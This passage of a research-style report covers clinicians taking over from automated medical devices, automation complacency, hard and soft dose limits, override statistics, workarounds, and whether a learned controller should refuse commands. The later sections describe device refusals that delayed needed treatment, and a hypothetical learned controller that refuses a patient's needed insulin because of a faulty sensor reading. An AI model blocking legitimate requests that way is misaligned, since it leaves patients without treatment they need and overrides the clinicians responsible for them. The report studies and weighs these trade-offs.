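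Entering the treatment can also be slow for someone who does not know the device. *A heuristics matrix for evaluating the learnability of safety critical medical systems* (Turner, Bowen and Moxham-Bettridge, 2025) assessed Medtronic's MiniMed 770G insulin pump against a list of design principles. It concluded that the pump often supports its main users well, but that people who use it rarely or have never used it may struggle in an emergency. The study did not test the pump with users, so it did not measure how long these people would take.

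### How automation makes people less ready

Automatic control can leave people less prepared to take over. In its guidance, FDA defines four such problems and also warns of mode confusion, in which a user misunderstands the device's current mode. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Problem | What happens | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | The user checks the device less often or less carefully | After many quiet nights, a nurse looks at an automatic ventilator once an hour instead of every 15 minutes |
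| Automation bias | The user believes the device without verifying what it shows | A parent trusts a normal glucose reading although the child is sweating and shaking |
| Loss of situational awareness | The user no longer knows the state of the patient or device | A nurse knows that blood pressure is normal, but not that the drug dose has tripled |
| Skill degradation | The user gets worse at decisions that the device usually makes | A doctor who rarely sets a ventilator by hand takes longer to choose safe settings |
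| Mode confusion | The user thinks the device is in a different mode | An insulin user waits for the pump to correct high glucose, but it has returned to its fixed basal rate |

Automatic ventilation can leave clinicians with much less practice at adjusting ventilators. In *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation*, a small randomised study of patients with severe lung injury, clinicians made a median of two manual adjustments in 48 hours with automatic ventilation and 17 with conventional ventilation. Fewer adjustments save work, but they also give clinicians fewer decisions to make and fewer reasons to look closely at the patient. The study did not test whether the clinicians' skills declined.

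Telling staff to stay alert is unlikely to be enough. FDA suggests that trainees experience complacency, missed alerts and automation failures in practice sessions. For example, a simulator could run normally for an hour and then show a false reading, so trainees learn how long they take to question it.

### When good control masks a decline

A controller can keep a patient's readings normal while the patient gets worse. The FDA warns that automatic treatment adjustments can prevent the change in a vital sign that would have set off an alarm. The clinician may also miss the warning sign that the patient needs a higher dose, because the controller raises it automatically.

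Suppose a patient is bleeding internally while a controller adjusts norepinephrine. Over an hour, the controller raises the dose from 5 to 30 micrograms a minute, which is its limit, and blood pressure stays normal throughout. Once the dose can rise no further, the pressure falls and the alarm sounds. The clinician then takes over a patient who has lost a lot of blood and is already on the maximum dose.

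An alarm based on the dose would give the clinician more time. If the dose rises steadily in this example, it passes 15 micrograms a minute after 24 minutes, which is 36 minutes before it reaches the limit. Such an alarm would also sound when the dose rises for a harmless reason, so its threshold needs to be set as carefully as any other alarm's.

The same thing can happen with ventilation. A controller might keep blood oxygen at 94% by raising the oxygen concentration in the supplied gas from 30% to 80% as the lungs fail. A learned controller that coordinates several treatments could compensate for longer than a simple one, so the patient might be sicker when the clinician takes over.

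### How often clinicians step in during trials

The largest recent trial of closed-loop ventilation is ACTiVE, reported in *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026). It included 1,201 adults in seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Half received INTELLiVENT-ASV, which automatically adjusts breathing support and oxygen, and half received conventional ventilation under a strict protocol. In the first 28 days, patients had a median of 16.7 days alive and off the ventilator with automatic ventilation and 16.3 with conventional ventilation. The difference was not significant.

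Patients in the automatic group spent a median of 96% of their ventilated hours in the assigned mode, according to *ACTiVE*, a review on the critical-care website The Bottom Line. Staff could override the preset targets at any time. In the automatic group, 14.4% of patients needed rescue treatments, mainly being turned onto their front, compared with 20.3% in the conventional group, but this difference was not significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons. The trial is good evidence that this fixed-rule controller works about as well as expert care when intensive care staff are close by. It did not test how patients would fare if staff were slow to respond.

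An older study, *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients* (Arnal, Garnero and colleagues, 2013), gives more detail on why staff intervened. It followed 100 patients for a total of 392 days on the same type of ventilation. Ventilation was fully automatic 95% of the time, and staff never had a medical reason to switch to another mode, but they did turn off parts of the automation. In seven patients, five of whom were in shock, they turned off automatic oxygen control for a day because the blood-oxygen signal was poor. In two others, they turned off automatic control of breathing because of a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

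Poor circulation weakens the signal from a finger sensor, so the same illness can both disable the controller and make manual treatment urgent. Clinicians may therefore have to take over most often with the sickest patients, when they have the least time to do so. ACTiVE excluded patients whose oxygen readings were known to be unreliable, for example because of carbon monoxide poisoning. This exclusion may have reduced the number of sensor problems.

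In anaesthesia, a specialist usually stays with the patient throughout. Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues (2023), in *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, randomly assigned 120 surgical patients to automatic or manual control of three drugs, for sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation. All three effects were adequate for 87% of the operation with automatic control and 65% with manual control. When planning the trial, the researchers allowed for 5% of automatic cases switching to manual control. One of the 60 patients in the automatic group left the trial during surgery. An anaesthesiologist monitored every automatic case continually, and Nagata and colleagues write that the anaesthesiologist must respond quickly if a monitor or infusion line fails.

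Studies of automatic blood-pressure control are smaller. In *Systolic Arterial Pressure Control Using an Automated Closed-Loop System for Vasopressor Infusion*, clinicians never had to override the system or use the backup pump during 12 operations. With so few patients, the true rate of intervention could be as high as about 22%.

*Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) reviews six randomised trials with 215 patients. In the trials whose results could be combined, automatic control kept blood pressure on target for 34 percentage points more of the time than manual control. Observation lasted only a few hours in most trials, and there were too few patients to judge rare harms. If the benefit is real, even a prompt takeover moves the patient to less precise treatment.

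These trials tested controllers based on rules, formulas and patient models, not ones that had learned how to treat patients. They measured how well treatment worked and sometimes how often staff stepped in, but not how long a takeover took. Staff might need to take over from a learned controller more often if many patients are unlike those it was trained on, or less often if it adjusts better to differences between patients.

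### Surgical robots that fail during an operation

Surgical robots provide more evidence of what happens when a machine fails during treatment. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* summarises Alemzadeh and colleagues' analysis of 10,624 reports sent to the FDA between 2000 and 2013. In 10.4% of the reports, the fault or injury interrupted the operation. Staff restarted the system in 3.1% of reports, converted to surgery without the robot in 7.3%, and rescheduled the operation in 2.5%, with some overlap. An estimated 1.75 million robotic operations took place in that period, so about one in 1,600 had a reported interruption. The true rate was probably higher, because hospitals do not report every fault.

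Later reports on robotic hip replacement give some idea of the delay. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* covers 521 reports from 2017 to 2021. Surgery was delayed in 28% of them, by an average of 17.9 minutes and at most an hour. Surgeons switched to manual technique in 71 cases and cancelled none. An 18-minute delay may be tolerable during a hip replacement, but not while a large blood vessel is bleeding.

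Studies that count all operations, not only those with reported problems, show that most conversions have other causes:

- In *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies*, the Senhance robot malfunctioned in 10 of 295 operations (3.4%). Surgeons converted only three operations (1%), mostly because of difficult anatomy.
- In *The Hugo™ RAS system in gynecologic robotic surgery*, surgeons converted six operations (1.35%), two of them because the console malfunctioned.
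- In *Real-world performance of the SSI Mantra™ robotic system*, surgeons converted 152 of 3,694 operations (4.1%) to open surgery, for all causes combined.

Surgeons controlled or guided these robots, so they knew what stage the operation had reached when something failed. Taking over from a robot that operates by itself would probably be harder. In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, patients expected their surgeon to be in the room and ready to intervene even if the robot did the work. But a surgeon in the room who has stopped following the operation still has to work out what the robot has done.

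There is very little evidence on how long a clinician needs to take over. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, time is the most important factor when an autonomous surgical system hands over control, yet researchers rarely assess the handover. *RFM-HRI* (2026) recorded how 41 healthcare workers and laypeople reacted when a hidden operator made a medical item-retrieval robot fail. Each person took part in only one session. The study is useful for understanding how people react to a failing robot, but retrieving an item is very different from taking over a patient's treatment.

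*When seconds matter*, a review of emergencies in robotic surgery, recommends that teams have a fixed plan for troubleshooting and for converting from robotic surgery if a system error persists, and that they practise it in simulations. If a team has agreed in advance when to stop restarting the robot, it doesn't have to debate this during an emergency.

### When repeated takeovers make people give up

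For people with diabetes, taking over can become a regular chore. In some groups of users, the MiniMed 670G left automatic mode several times a week, and each time the user had to deal with the cause. *Closed-loop systems*, a review of users' experiences, reports that 33% of adults had stopped using the system by 12 months and 30% of children by six months. The main reasons were sensor alerts, too many alarms, and the work of calibrating the sensor and taking fingerstick readings.

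Other people keep the system but use automatic mode less. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* followed 71 children who started hybrid closed-loop treatment. Six stopped using automatic mode within six months, and four more stopped later. Average time in automatic mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 69% at three months and 63% at six months. The children who stopped and those who continued had similar glucose control at the start, so poor control beforehand does not seem to explain why some stopped.

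Neither source separates the effect of exits from the effects of alarms, calibration and sensor faults, which usually occur together. Rates of stopping also differ widely. In *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, which studied an open-source insulin system, 14% of participants stopped sending data within six months, but only 3% confirmed that they had stopped using the system. People who choose an open-source system may be unusually willing to tolerate technical problems. The technical problems participants reported most often involved connectivity and communication.

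Frequent exits can therefore leave a patient worse off, even if each one is a sensible response to a doubtful reading, because someone who turns off automatic control for good loses its protection on all the days when it would have worked properly. *Closed-loop systems* describes the 780G, which has fewer exits and needs less attention, as much easier to use. These pumps follow fixed rules, but users would probably tire of frequent exits from a learned controller too, since they would face the same alarms and extra work.

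### When a person in reserve is enough

*Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation* compares a fluid controller alerting a clinician with an autopilot alerting a pilot. The comparison fits an operating room fairly well, because an anaesthesiologist is already beside the patient, knows the case and can give drugs by hand. It is a poor fit for a home ventilator, since the only other person in the house may be asleep or may not know how to use a resuscitation bag.

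A human backup can make a device safe if the fallback mode protects the patient long enough for even a slow takeover. Insulin treatment often meets this condition, unless the preset basal rate is badly wrong or the responder is a young child. Pacing cannot meet it for a pacemaker-dependent patient.

Whether a clinician can take over in time also depends on staffing. In *Beyond equipoise*, Schultz, Buiteman-Kruizinga and colleagues (2026) note that ACTiVE and another large ventilation trial did not measure staff workload, although developers designed automatic ventilation partly to reduce it. Schultz and colleagues hope it might let clinicians safely care for more patients, but warn that it could also add work or just move it elsewhere. If hospitals respond by giving each nurse more patients, fewer people will be available to take over.

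Slow takeover is most dangerous when several devices fail together. Suppose one nurse looks after four patients on automatic ventilators and each takeover takes three minutes. If a network fault ends automatic control for all four at once, the last patient waits 12 minutes for the nurse to finish taking over. Copies of the same learned controller could also fail together, for example during an outbreak of a disease that was missing from their training data.

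When help may come too late, the device has to keep treating the patient without it. Nagata and colleagues' anaesthesia system did this when its brain-wave signal became unreliable. It gradually raised the target level of the sedative and never let the target fall below a fixed minimum, so that the patient would not wake during surgery. Because of the minimum, one patient was often more deeply sedated than intended. This was reasonable with an anaesthesiologist in the room to watch for the effects of too much sedative, but it could be dangerous if nobody were there.

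Designers should plan for slow takeovers rather than typical ones. If most nurses take over within two minutes but one in 20 takes ten, a fallback mode that is safe for five minutes will stop being safe before the nurse takes over for about one patient in 20. For most of the devices described here, nobody has published the takeover times needed to make this calculation.

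## Should a device be able to refuse a clinician's or patient's command?

A device may refuse a clinician's command even when the clinician reaches the patient in time. The refusal might stop a tenfold overdose caused by a misplaced decimal point, or delay a dose the patient urgently needs. Most of the evidence comes from prescribing software and infusion pumps with fixed limits. It shows how people respond to a refusal, and those findings should carry over to devices with learned controllers. It does not show how often a learned controller would be right to refuse.

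### Forms of refusal

Many hospital infusion pumps contain a drug library, a list of the doses the hospital allows for each drug. When a nurse enters a dose outside the allowed range, the pump either gives a warning (a soft limit) or blocks the dose (a hard limit). Soft limits leave room for clinical judgement, while hard limits apply to doses that would be toxic or likely to cause harm, according to *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times*. If the pump blocks a dose, the nurse has to enter a different one or switch the pump to basic mode, which does not use the drug library.

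Prescribing software can similarly block an order with a "hard stop". According to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, some hard stops let the user continue after an extra step, such as calling a pharmacist. These hard stops are less strict than a true hard limit, because the prescriber can still go ahead if a second person agrees.

After each dose, a patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pump for opioids does not respond to the button for a set interval, called the lockout. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) gives typical lockouts of 6 to 10 minutes and a limit on the total dose over one to four hours. If each press gives 1 mg of morphine and the lockout lasts 10 minutes, the patient can get about 6 mg an hour, or 24 mg in four hours. A four-hour limit of 20 mg would stop delivery before the patient reached 24 mg.

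The lockout interval gives each dose some time to act before the patient can request another. It applies to the patient, while a nurse with the right key or code can change the settings. But a simple timer doesn't account for the patient's condition, so someone in severe pain waits as long as someone who is already drowsy.

Closed-loop devices also limit their own algorithms, for example by capping automatic insulin delivery. When illness or a high-fat meal raises the patient's insulin needs above the cap, the user has to add a manual correction dose, which can cause low glucose if it is too large. A cap on the algorithm is therefore easier to justify if a person can exceed it. However, some designers have removed the manual correction dose.

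### The hard-stop trial that ended early

The best-known experiment on hard stops took place at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals in 2006 and 2007. It concerned the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together make bleeding much more likely. Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians to two groups (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*). For 986 of them, pharmacists phoned to warn about the combination, as was already hospital policy. The other 985 received a nearly hard stop on the screen.

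The new alert blocked the order unless the clinician phoned the pharmacy or recorded that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the hard-stop group. In the comparison group, it happened after 13.5% of the 148 recorded orders that would have triggered the alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined.

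The hospital's ethics board ended the trial after six months because the alert had delayed treatment in four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two waited one and three days for warfarin. Yet the board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the alert to the comparison group.

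About one in 13 of the 52 patients with alerts in the hard-stop group had a delay that the researchers linked to the alert. These delays were serious, but the researchers found no infection or blood clot in the patients' records that the delays could have caused. They did not measure whether the alert prevented bleeding. The trial therefore shows that a hard stop can change prescribing and delay needed treatment, but not whether patients were better or worse off overall.

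The alert's wording may have contributed to the delays. It made an exception for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic, but its instruction to clinicians ordering warfarin was to stop the antibiotic first, with no exception for patients who urgently needed warfarin. Two of the four delays were in warfarin treatment, which suggests that the designers had planned only for emergencies that required the antibiotic.

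An alert that required a response but did not block the order made clinicians no more likely to change it than an alert that required no response. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested an alert for warfarin combined with common anti-inflammatory painkillers. One group of clinicians had to respond to the alert, while the other saw a commercial alert that required no response. Clinicians made the desired choice after 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of those that did not.

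*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers et al., 2018) reviewed 32 studies of hard stops. Health outcomes improved in 79% of the studies that measured them, and measures of care such as correct ordering improved in 88%. Four studies compared hard and soft stops directly, and hard stops worked better in three. But only 11 studies reported on unintended consequences, which included delayed care and staff avoiding the blocked process. The review therefore cannot show how common these problems are.

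The 2025 review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that randomised trials supported only alerts that interrupt the prescriber, but it cited the Pennsylvania delays as a reason for caution. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom said hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously", when there is no acceptable alternative. Strom gave the example of isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, prescribed to a pregnant patient.

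### Soft and hard limits on infusion pumps

Infusion pumps show the same difference between soft and hard limits. Trbovich, Pinkney and Cafazzo (2010), in *The impact of traditional and smart pump infusion technology*, asked 24 nurses to give drugs on a simulated ward. Each nurse used a traditional pump, a smart pump with a drug library, and a smart pump that also read barcodes. The researchers planted errors in the tasks, including doses beyond a soft or hard limit.

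When the dose was beyond a hard limit, 75% of the nurses corrected it with the smart pump and 79% with the barcode pump, compared with 38% with the traditional pump. When it was beyond only a soft limit, where nurses could dismiss the warning, the type of pump made no significant difference, even though the traditional pump gave no warning.

All the planted doses were wrong, so every block in the experiment was correct, and the study could not measure how often a hard limit would stop a dose that a real patient needed. Even with the hard limit, about a quarter of the nurses did not correct the error.

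*Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors* (Vadiei, Shuman and colleagues, 2017) compared 19,377 pump entries made before five hospitals added upper hard limits for vasopressors with 46,303 made afterwards. The share of alerts that were effective rose from 23.0% to 37.3%. Doses above the soft limit exceeded it by an average of 95%, down from 188%.

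Some of that improvement is automatic, because a nurse cannot dismiss a hard limit. The study also had no control group and did not report whether patients' blood pressure was better or worse. A smaller excess above the soft limit could mean fewer typing errors, but also that some patients in severe shock had to wait for a higher dose.

### How often people override, and how often they are right

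Nurses override most soft limits. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Clinicians overrode an average of 92.9% of soft-limit alerts and 97.8% of alerts about a large change in rate. *High-alert medication administration and intravenous smart pumps* (Marwitz, Giuliano and Su, 2019) also found that clinicians overrode most alerts, whatever the type of pump.

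Two single-hospital studies provide a comparison. Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, studied continuous infusions in a US neonatal intensive care unit. Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*, studied five units in Bogotá during the first year of a new monitoring platform. The two hospitals' rates of hard-limit blocks and the basic-mode share for the 90 institutions are calculated from the published counts.

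| Setting | Infusions studied | Soft-limit alerts overridden | Hard-limit blocks per 100 infusions using the library | Infusions in basic mode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 institutions | 13.7 million | 92.9% | 2.5 | 4% | Souza and colleagues |
| Newborn intensive care, US | About 370,000 starts | 79% (upper limits only) | 0.05 (upper limits only) | 13% | Melton and colleagues |
| Adult intensive care, Bogotá | 35,738 | Not reported | 24 | 34% | Narváez-Martínez and colleagues |

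The rate of hard-limit blocks was almost 500 times as high in Bogotá as in the newborn unit. The hospitals counted events differently and treated different patients, but a gap this large suggests that the rate also depends heavily on where each hospital sets its limits. One hospital's results are therefore a poor guide to how another's hard limits will perform.

Souza and colleagues, who work for the pump maker Baxter, call an alert a "good catch" when the user changes the programmed infusion afterwards. Hard limits accounted for 68% of good catches, but the study counted every hard-limit event as one. The researchers also could not tell whether the original dose would have harmed the patient, so their figures on blocked doses don't show how often blocking was right.

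The pumps studied by Melton and colleagues blocked 160 attempts to exceed a hard upper limit, some at many times the maximum dose. The researchers reviewed 20 of these blocks by hand and found a true dose discrepancy in 15. In the other five, nurses were probably trying to fill the tubing faster before starting treatment. The sample is too small for a reliable error rate, but it suggests that even a rarely triggered hard limit blocks some entries that are not dosing mistakes.

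Reviewers have examined many more overrides in prescribing software. The systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reports that reviewers judged 43.9% to 88.8% of dose-alert overrides appropriate, depending on the study. *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and Seger, 2019) reports a figure of almost 90% for maximum-dose alerts in intensive care. Insulin was the drug most often involved.

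An earlier study, *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (Wong, Amato and Seger, 2017), examined more than 47,000 overrides in intensive care. The vast majority were appropriate and did no harm. The study found seven adverse drug events in its sample, and these were more likely when the override was inappropriate. These studies concern prescriptions, so their figures do not show how many pump overrides were appropriate. A nurse entering a dose into a pump can press the wrong key, whereas a doctor who prescribes a high dose has usually thought about it.

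High override rates do not prove that clinicians are careless. In Melton and colleagues' study, one baby accounted for 75% of the unit's alerts in one month, including all 415 for the opioid hydromorphone. That baby may have needed unusually high doses. If the soft limits had been hard limits, nurses would have had to find another way to give the drug each time.

### How staff get around a limit

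The simplest way around a pump's hard limit is to leave the drug library. In Bogotá, the pumps allowed at most 0.8 micrograms per kilogram per minute of noradrenaline (norepinephrine). The blocked entries ranged from 0.9 to 280. An entry of 280 is almost certainly a mistake, but a doctor might choose 0.9 for a patient in severe shock. A nurse who leaves the library for basic mode to give 0.9 also loses the protection against accidentally entering 9 or 90.

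A limit that is slightly too strict can therefore leave the patient with no limit. Narváez-Martínez and colleagues did not record why staff used basic mode for a third of infusions, so the limits may not have been the reason. Melton and colleagues found a different cause in their unit, where the drug library lacked some of the intravenous fluids nurses were using.

According to *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System*, staff in some hospital departments bypassed the pump's drug library for 34% of infusions. The hospital found that some limits were too strict and changed them. In *The frequency of intravenous medication administration errors related to smart infusion pumps*, Schnock, Dykes and Albert (2017) watched nurses at work and found at least one error in 60% of infusions. Bypassing the smart pump was among the most common problems, although patients rarely came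 to harm.

Workarounds are also common with other safety checks. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* describes a study in which nurses worked around barcode checks in 62.7% of 5,793 drug administrations. Many safety checks add steps to a nurse's work, and nurses are most tempted to skip them when several patients need attention at once.

Dose limits also miss many mistakes that fall within the allowed range. For example, if the doctor ordered 5 units an hour, a pump that allows up to 10 will accept 8. The research protocol *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* cites a study by Husch and colleagues, who found 37 infusion-rate errors and 14 wrong drugs in one hospital. They estimated that smart pumps not connected to patients' prescriptions would have prevented only one of these errors.

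### The medication-cabinet override at Vanderbilt

A death at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in December 2017 is a strong argument for restricting overrides. A doctor had ordered midazolam, a sedative, for a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. A nurse searched for it in an automated medication cabinet by typing the first two letters of its brand name, Versed. The drug did not appear, so the nurse used the override function, which opened a wider list. The nurse then took vecuronium by mistake. Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing, and the patient died.

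The cabinet could have prevented this by requiring a pharmacist's approval or a second nurse's confirmation before releasing vecuronium, a paralysing drug that is dangerous for anyone without breathing support. Instead, the override gave access to it as easily as to an ordinary drug. The nurse did not notice the warning on the vial, so another warning on the screen might not have been enough.

The nurse replied that overriding had become routine. According to Kaiser Health News, communication problems between the hospital's patient records, pharmacy and cabinets had been delaying access to drugs, and staff used overrides to avoid the delays. The nurse said that this patient's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days. A medication-safety officer from the hospital testified that the technical problems had ended weeks before the death. In 2022 a jury convicted the nurse of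 criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult.

Both arguments could be right. The cabinet should not have released a paralysing drug so easily, but a hospital that relies on overrides for everyday supplies teaches its staff to treat them as routine. If the hospital had blocked all overrides without fixing the delays, patients might have waited for urgent drugs.

A narrower restriction would have been safer. After the death, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US patient-safety organisation, recommended that cabinets require at least five letters in a search. Someone looking for Versed would then have to type "VERSE" instead of "VE", which could also bring up vecuronium. This removes one cause of the mistake and adds only a few seconds in an emergency. The cabinet followed fixed rules, but users could just as easily get into the habit of overriding a learned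 system that often blocks legitimate requests.

### Two approaches to manual insulin

People with diabetes often want to give themselves extra insulin when their glucose stays high. The iLet, an insulin system made by Beta Bionics, does not let them request this correction dose. The user enters their body weight to start the system and announces each meal as usual in size, larger, or smaller. The algorithm determines all other insulin doses and adapts them over time.

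The device's main trial, *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Bionic Pancreas Research Group, 2022), assigned 219 people aged 6 to 79 to the iLet and 107 to their usual insulin treatment with a glucose sensor. After 13 weeks, average HbA1c, a measure of glucose over roughly three months, had fallen from 7.9% to 7.3% in the iLet group and stayed at 7.7% in the other group. Time with glucose below 54 mg/dL did not differ significantly between the groups.

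There were 17.7 severe low-glucose events per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 with usual treatment. That difference was not statistically significant either, but a 13-week trial is too short to rule out an increase in such a rare event. In an extension study with no control group, 90 people from the usual-treatment group used the iLet for 13 weeks, and their average HbA1c fell from 7.7% to 7.1%.

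These results show that many people can do well without manual correction doses. Because the iLet also automated the rest of the treatment, it is unclear whether removing the control caused the improvement. Researchers would need to compare the same system with and without a correction button to find out.

iLet users can still get around the lack of a manual correction button by announcing a meal they are not going to eat or by injecting insulin with a pen. Clinicians who train iLet users warn against both. The device has no record of injected insulin and may give more on top of it. A false meal announcement can also distort later meal doses, because the algorithm adjusts them according to what happened after earlier ones. A manual correction button would at least give the device an accurate record of the extra insulin.

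The Cambridge system, an app called CamAPS FX, lets users ask for more insulin without choosing the dose. In its "Boost" mode, the algorithm delivers about 35% more than usual for a period the user chooses. It keeps adjusting the dose to the glucose reading and ends Boost when glucose reaches the target. The opposite mode, "Ease off", raises the target, lowers delivery, and stops insulin if glucose falls below 126 mg/dL.

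Suppose the algorithm would normally give 2 units of insulin an hour. Boost would raise this to about 2.7 units, adding 1.2 units over 103 minutes, the median duration on days when people used it. If glucose starts falling quickly, the algorithm can cut the dose, whereas a manual correction of 1.2 units would already be in the body.

*Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* (Ware, Wilinska and colleagues, 2022) compared days with and without Boost in 76 people aged 1 to 80, using eight weeks of records from home use. The study excluded people with fewer than ten days with Boost or fewer than ten without it.

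| Measure | Days with Boost | Days without Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Days analysed | 1,785 | 2,148 |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 3.18% | 3.28% |
| Time below 54 mg/dL | 0.60% | 0.57% |
| Time in range (70–180 mg/dL) | 69.1% | 78.6% |
| Time above 300 mg/dL | 2.37% | 0.98% |

The differences in low glucose were not significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in time below 70 mg/dL ran from about four minutes a day less with Boost to one minute more. High glucose was more common on Boost days, probably because people turned Boost on in response to it.

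This is reassuring but leaves some doubt about safety. People should spend less time with low glucose on days when their glucose runs high, so similar figures could hide a small increase caused by Boost. If someone used Boost late in the evening and had low glucose after midnight, the study counted the low glucose under the next day. The researchers also did not compare Boost with manual correction doses or record why people used it.

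An iLet user who feels that the algorithm is giving too little insulin has no approved way to ask for more between meals. A Boost user can tell the algorithm about things the sensor cannot detect, such as the start of an illness, but the algorithm still controls the dose. No trial has compared the two approaches directly.

### The case for refusal and the case for clinician authority

People are most likely to make mistakes and dismiss warnings when they are tired or in a hurry. Many dosing mistakes cannot be undone once the drug is in the body. Shneiderman warns that too much human control can allow deadly errors, and gives the example of a safeguard that prevents aircraft engines from going into reverse until the wheels are on the ground. A hard limit can give similar protection against a clearly lethal dose.

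The main reply is that an aircraft is either on the ground or in the air, while a safe dose varies between patients. The people who set a drug limit have not seen the patient who will need an exception. The Pennsylvania alert was based on a dangerous interaction, but it delayed treatment for patients whose doctors had good reasons to proceed. Doctors could phone the pharmacy, yet some delays lasted days.

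Supporters of clinician authority argue that the person at the bedside can see things the device cannot and is responsible for the outcome. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a practitioner, patient or representative should be able to reject any decision by a medical AI agent, and that the system should record who did so. The paper concerns agents based on large language models and does not test how such overrides would affect patients.

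A device can respect a clinician's judgement without carrying out every command they enter. If a nurse mistypes 0.28 as 280, blocking the entry helps them do what they intended. But if a doctor deliberately raises a dose from 0.8 to 0.9, a block overrules the doctor's judgement.

A device cannot detect what someone intended, but the size of a dose can suggest a mistake. Hospitals can therefore set soft limits near the edge of normal treatment and hard limits much further out, where a typing error is the most likely explanation. For noradrenaline, the soft limit might be 0.8 and the hard limit several times higher. The right gap between the limits depends on the drug, since some drugs can be lethal at only a few times the usual dose.

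Whether a device should refuse a command also depends on whether the command would increase or decrease treatment. A request for less opioid is usually safer to accept than a request for more, because staff can restart the drug if the patient is in pain. The same rule would be dangerous for a ventilator or pacemaker, so designers need to consider which action is harder to undo for each treatment.

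Who gives the command also matters, even after the device has confirmed their identity. An opioid can make patients drowsy and impair their judgement, so a lockout protects them when they may be unable to protect themselves. An adult with diabetes may have years of experience with their own insulin needs. That experience is a good reason to give them more control than a patient with a PCA pump, although severe low glucose can also impair judgement.

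### When a learned controller refuses

A learned controller could refuse commands more appropriately than a fixed dose limit because it can account for the individual patient. It might detect that a normal dose of insulin is dangerous for someone who has just exercised, or that a baby who has received opioids for weeks needs more than usual. Wong and colleagues, who studied dose alerts in 2019, called for more intelligent decision support. If a learned system could remove most of the unnecessary alerts, clinicians might pay more attention to the rest.

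A learned controller's refusals would also be harder to check. Clinicians can read a fixed limit in advance and argue about whether it is right. In Melton and colleagues' unit, a group of staff reviewed the drug library every month and changed it four or five times a year. A learned controller may not have a clear limit to review, and a small change in the patient's readings could lead it to block a dose it accepted the day before.

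A learned refusal can also fail because of the same faulty reading that caused the wrong treatment. Suppose a damaged sensor reads 90 mg/dL when a patient's glucose is really 250. The controller gives too little insulin. When the patient does a fingerstick test and asks for a correction dose, the controller refuses because it predicts that glucose will fall too low. A fixed limit of 10 units per dose is less precise, but it would allow the 3 or 4 units the patient needs because it does not depend on the sensor reading.

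For these reasons, a refusal based on a learned model should not be as binding as a hard limit on an extreme dose. The device could treat the refusal as a soft limit, show which reading or prediction caused it, and let an authorised person override it. A separate, fixed hard limit could still block a dose far outside the normal range. Shneiderman describes a similar PCA pump, which would use machine learning to choose doses, prevent overdosing, and explain to patients why it limits their medication.

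Trbovich and colleagues' experiment suggests that a soft limit may still fail to stop a dangerous command. If a learned system proved much better than clinicians at recognising certain errors, there would be a good case for letting it block commands containing those errors or require a second person's approval. Developers would first need to show that the system is better in the kinds of patients who will use the device.

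The system could first run silently, recording which commands it would have refused but not blocking them. Independent clinicians could then review those commands and what happened to the patients. They would also need to review a sample of the commands it would have allowed, to find the errors it missed. Past override records alone would be poor training data. Clinicians override more than 90% of soft-limit alerts on pumps, so a system trained to predict their response could score well by allowing almost everything.

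## How can a device admit a clinician in an emergency and keep others out?

Dose limits restrict commands based on their content. A device may also have to check who is giving a command. In an emergency, the person who can help may have no password and no time to get one, so a rule that keeps strangers out can also keep out the doctor.

The evidence comes from pacemakers, defibrillators and insulin pumps that follow fixed rules, but most of it should apply equally to devices with learned controllers.

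### Responding to a suspicious command

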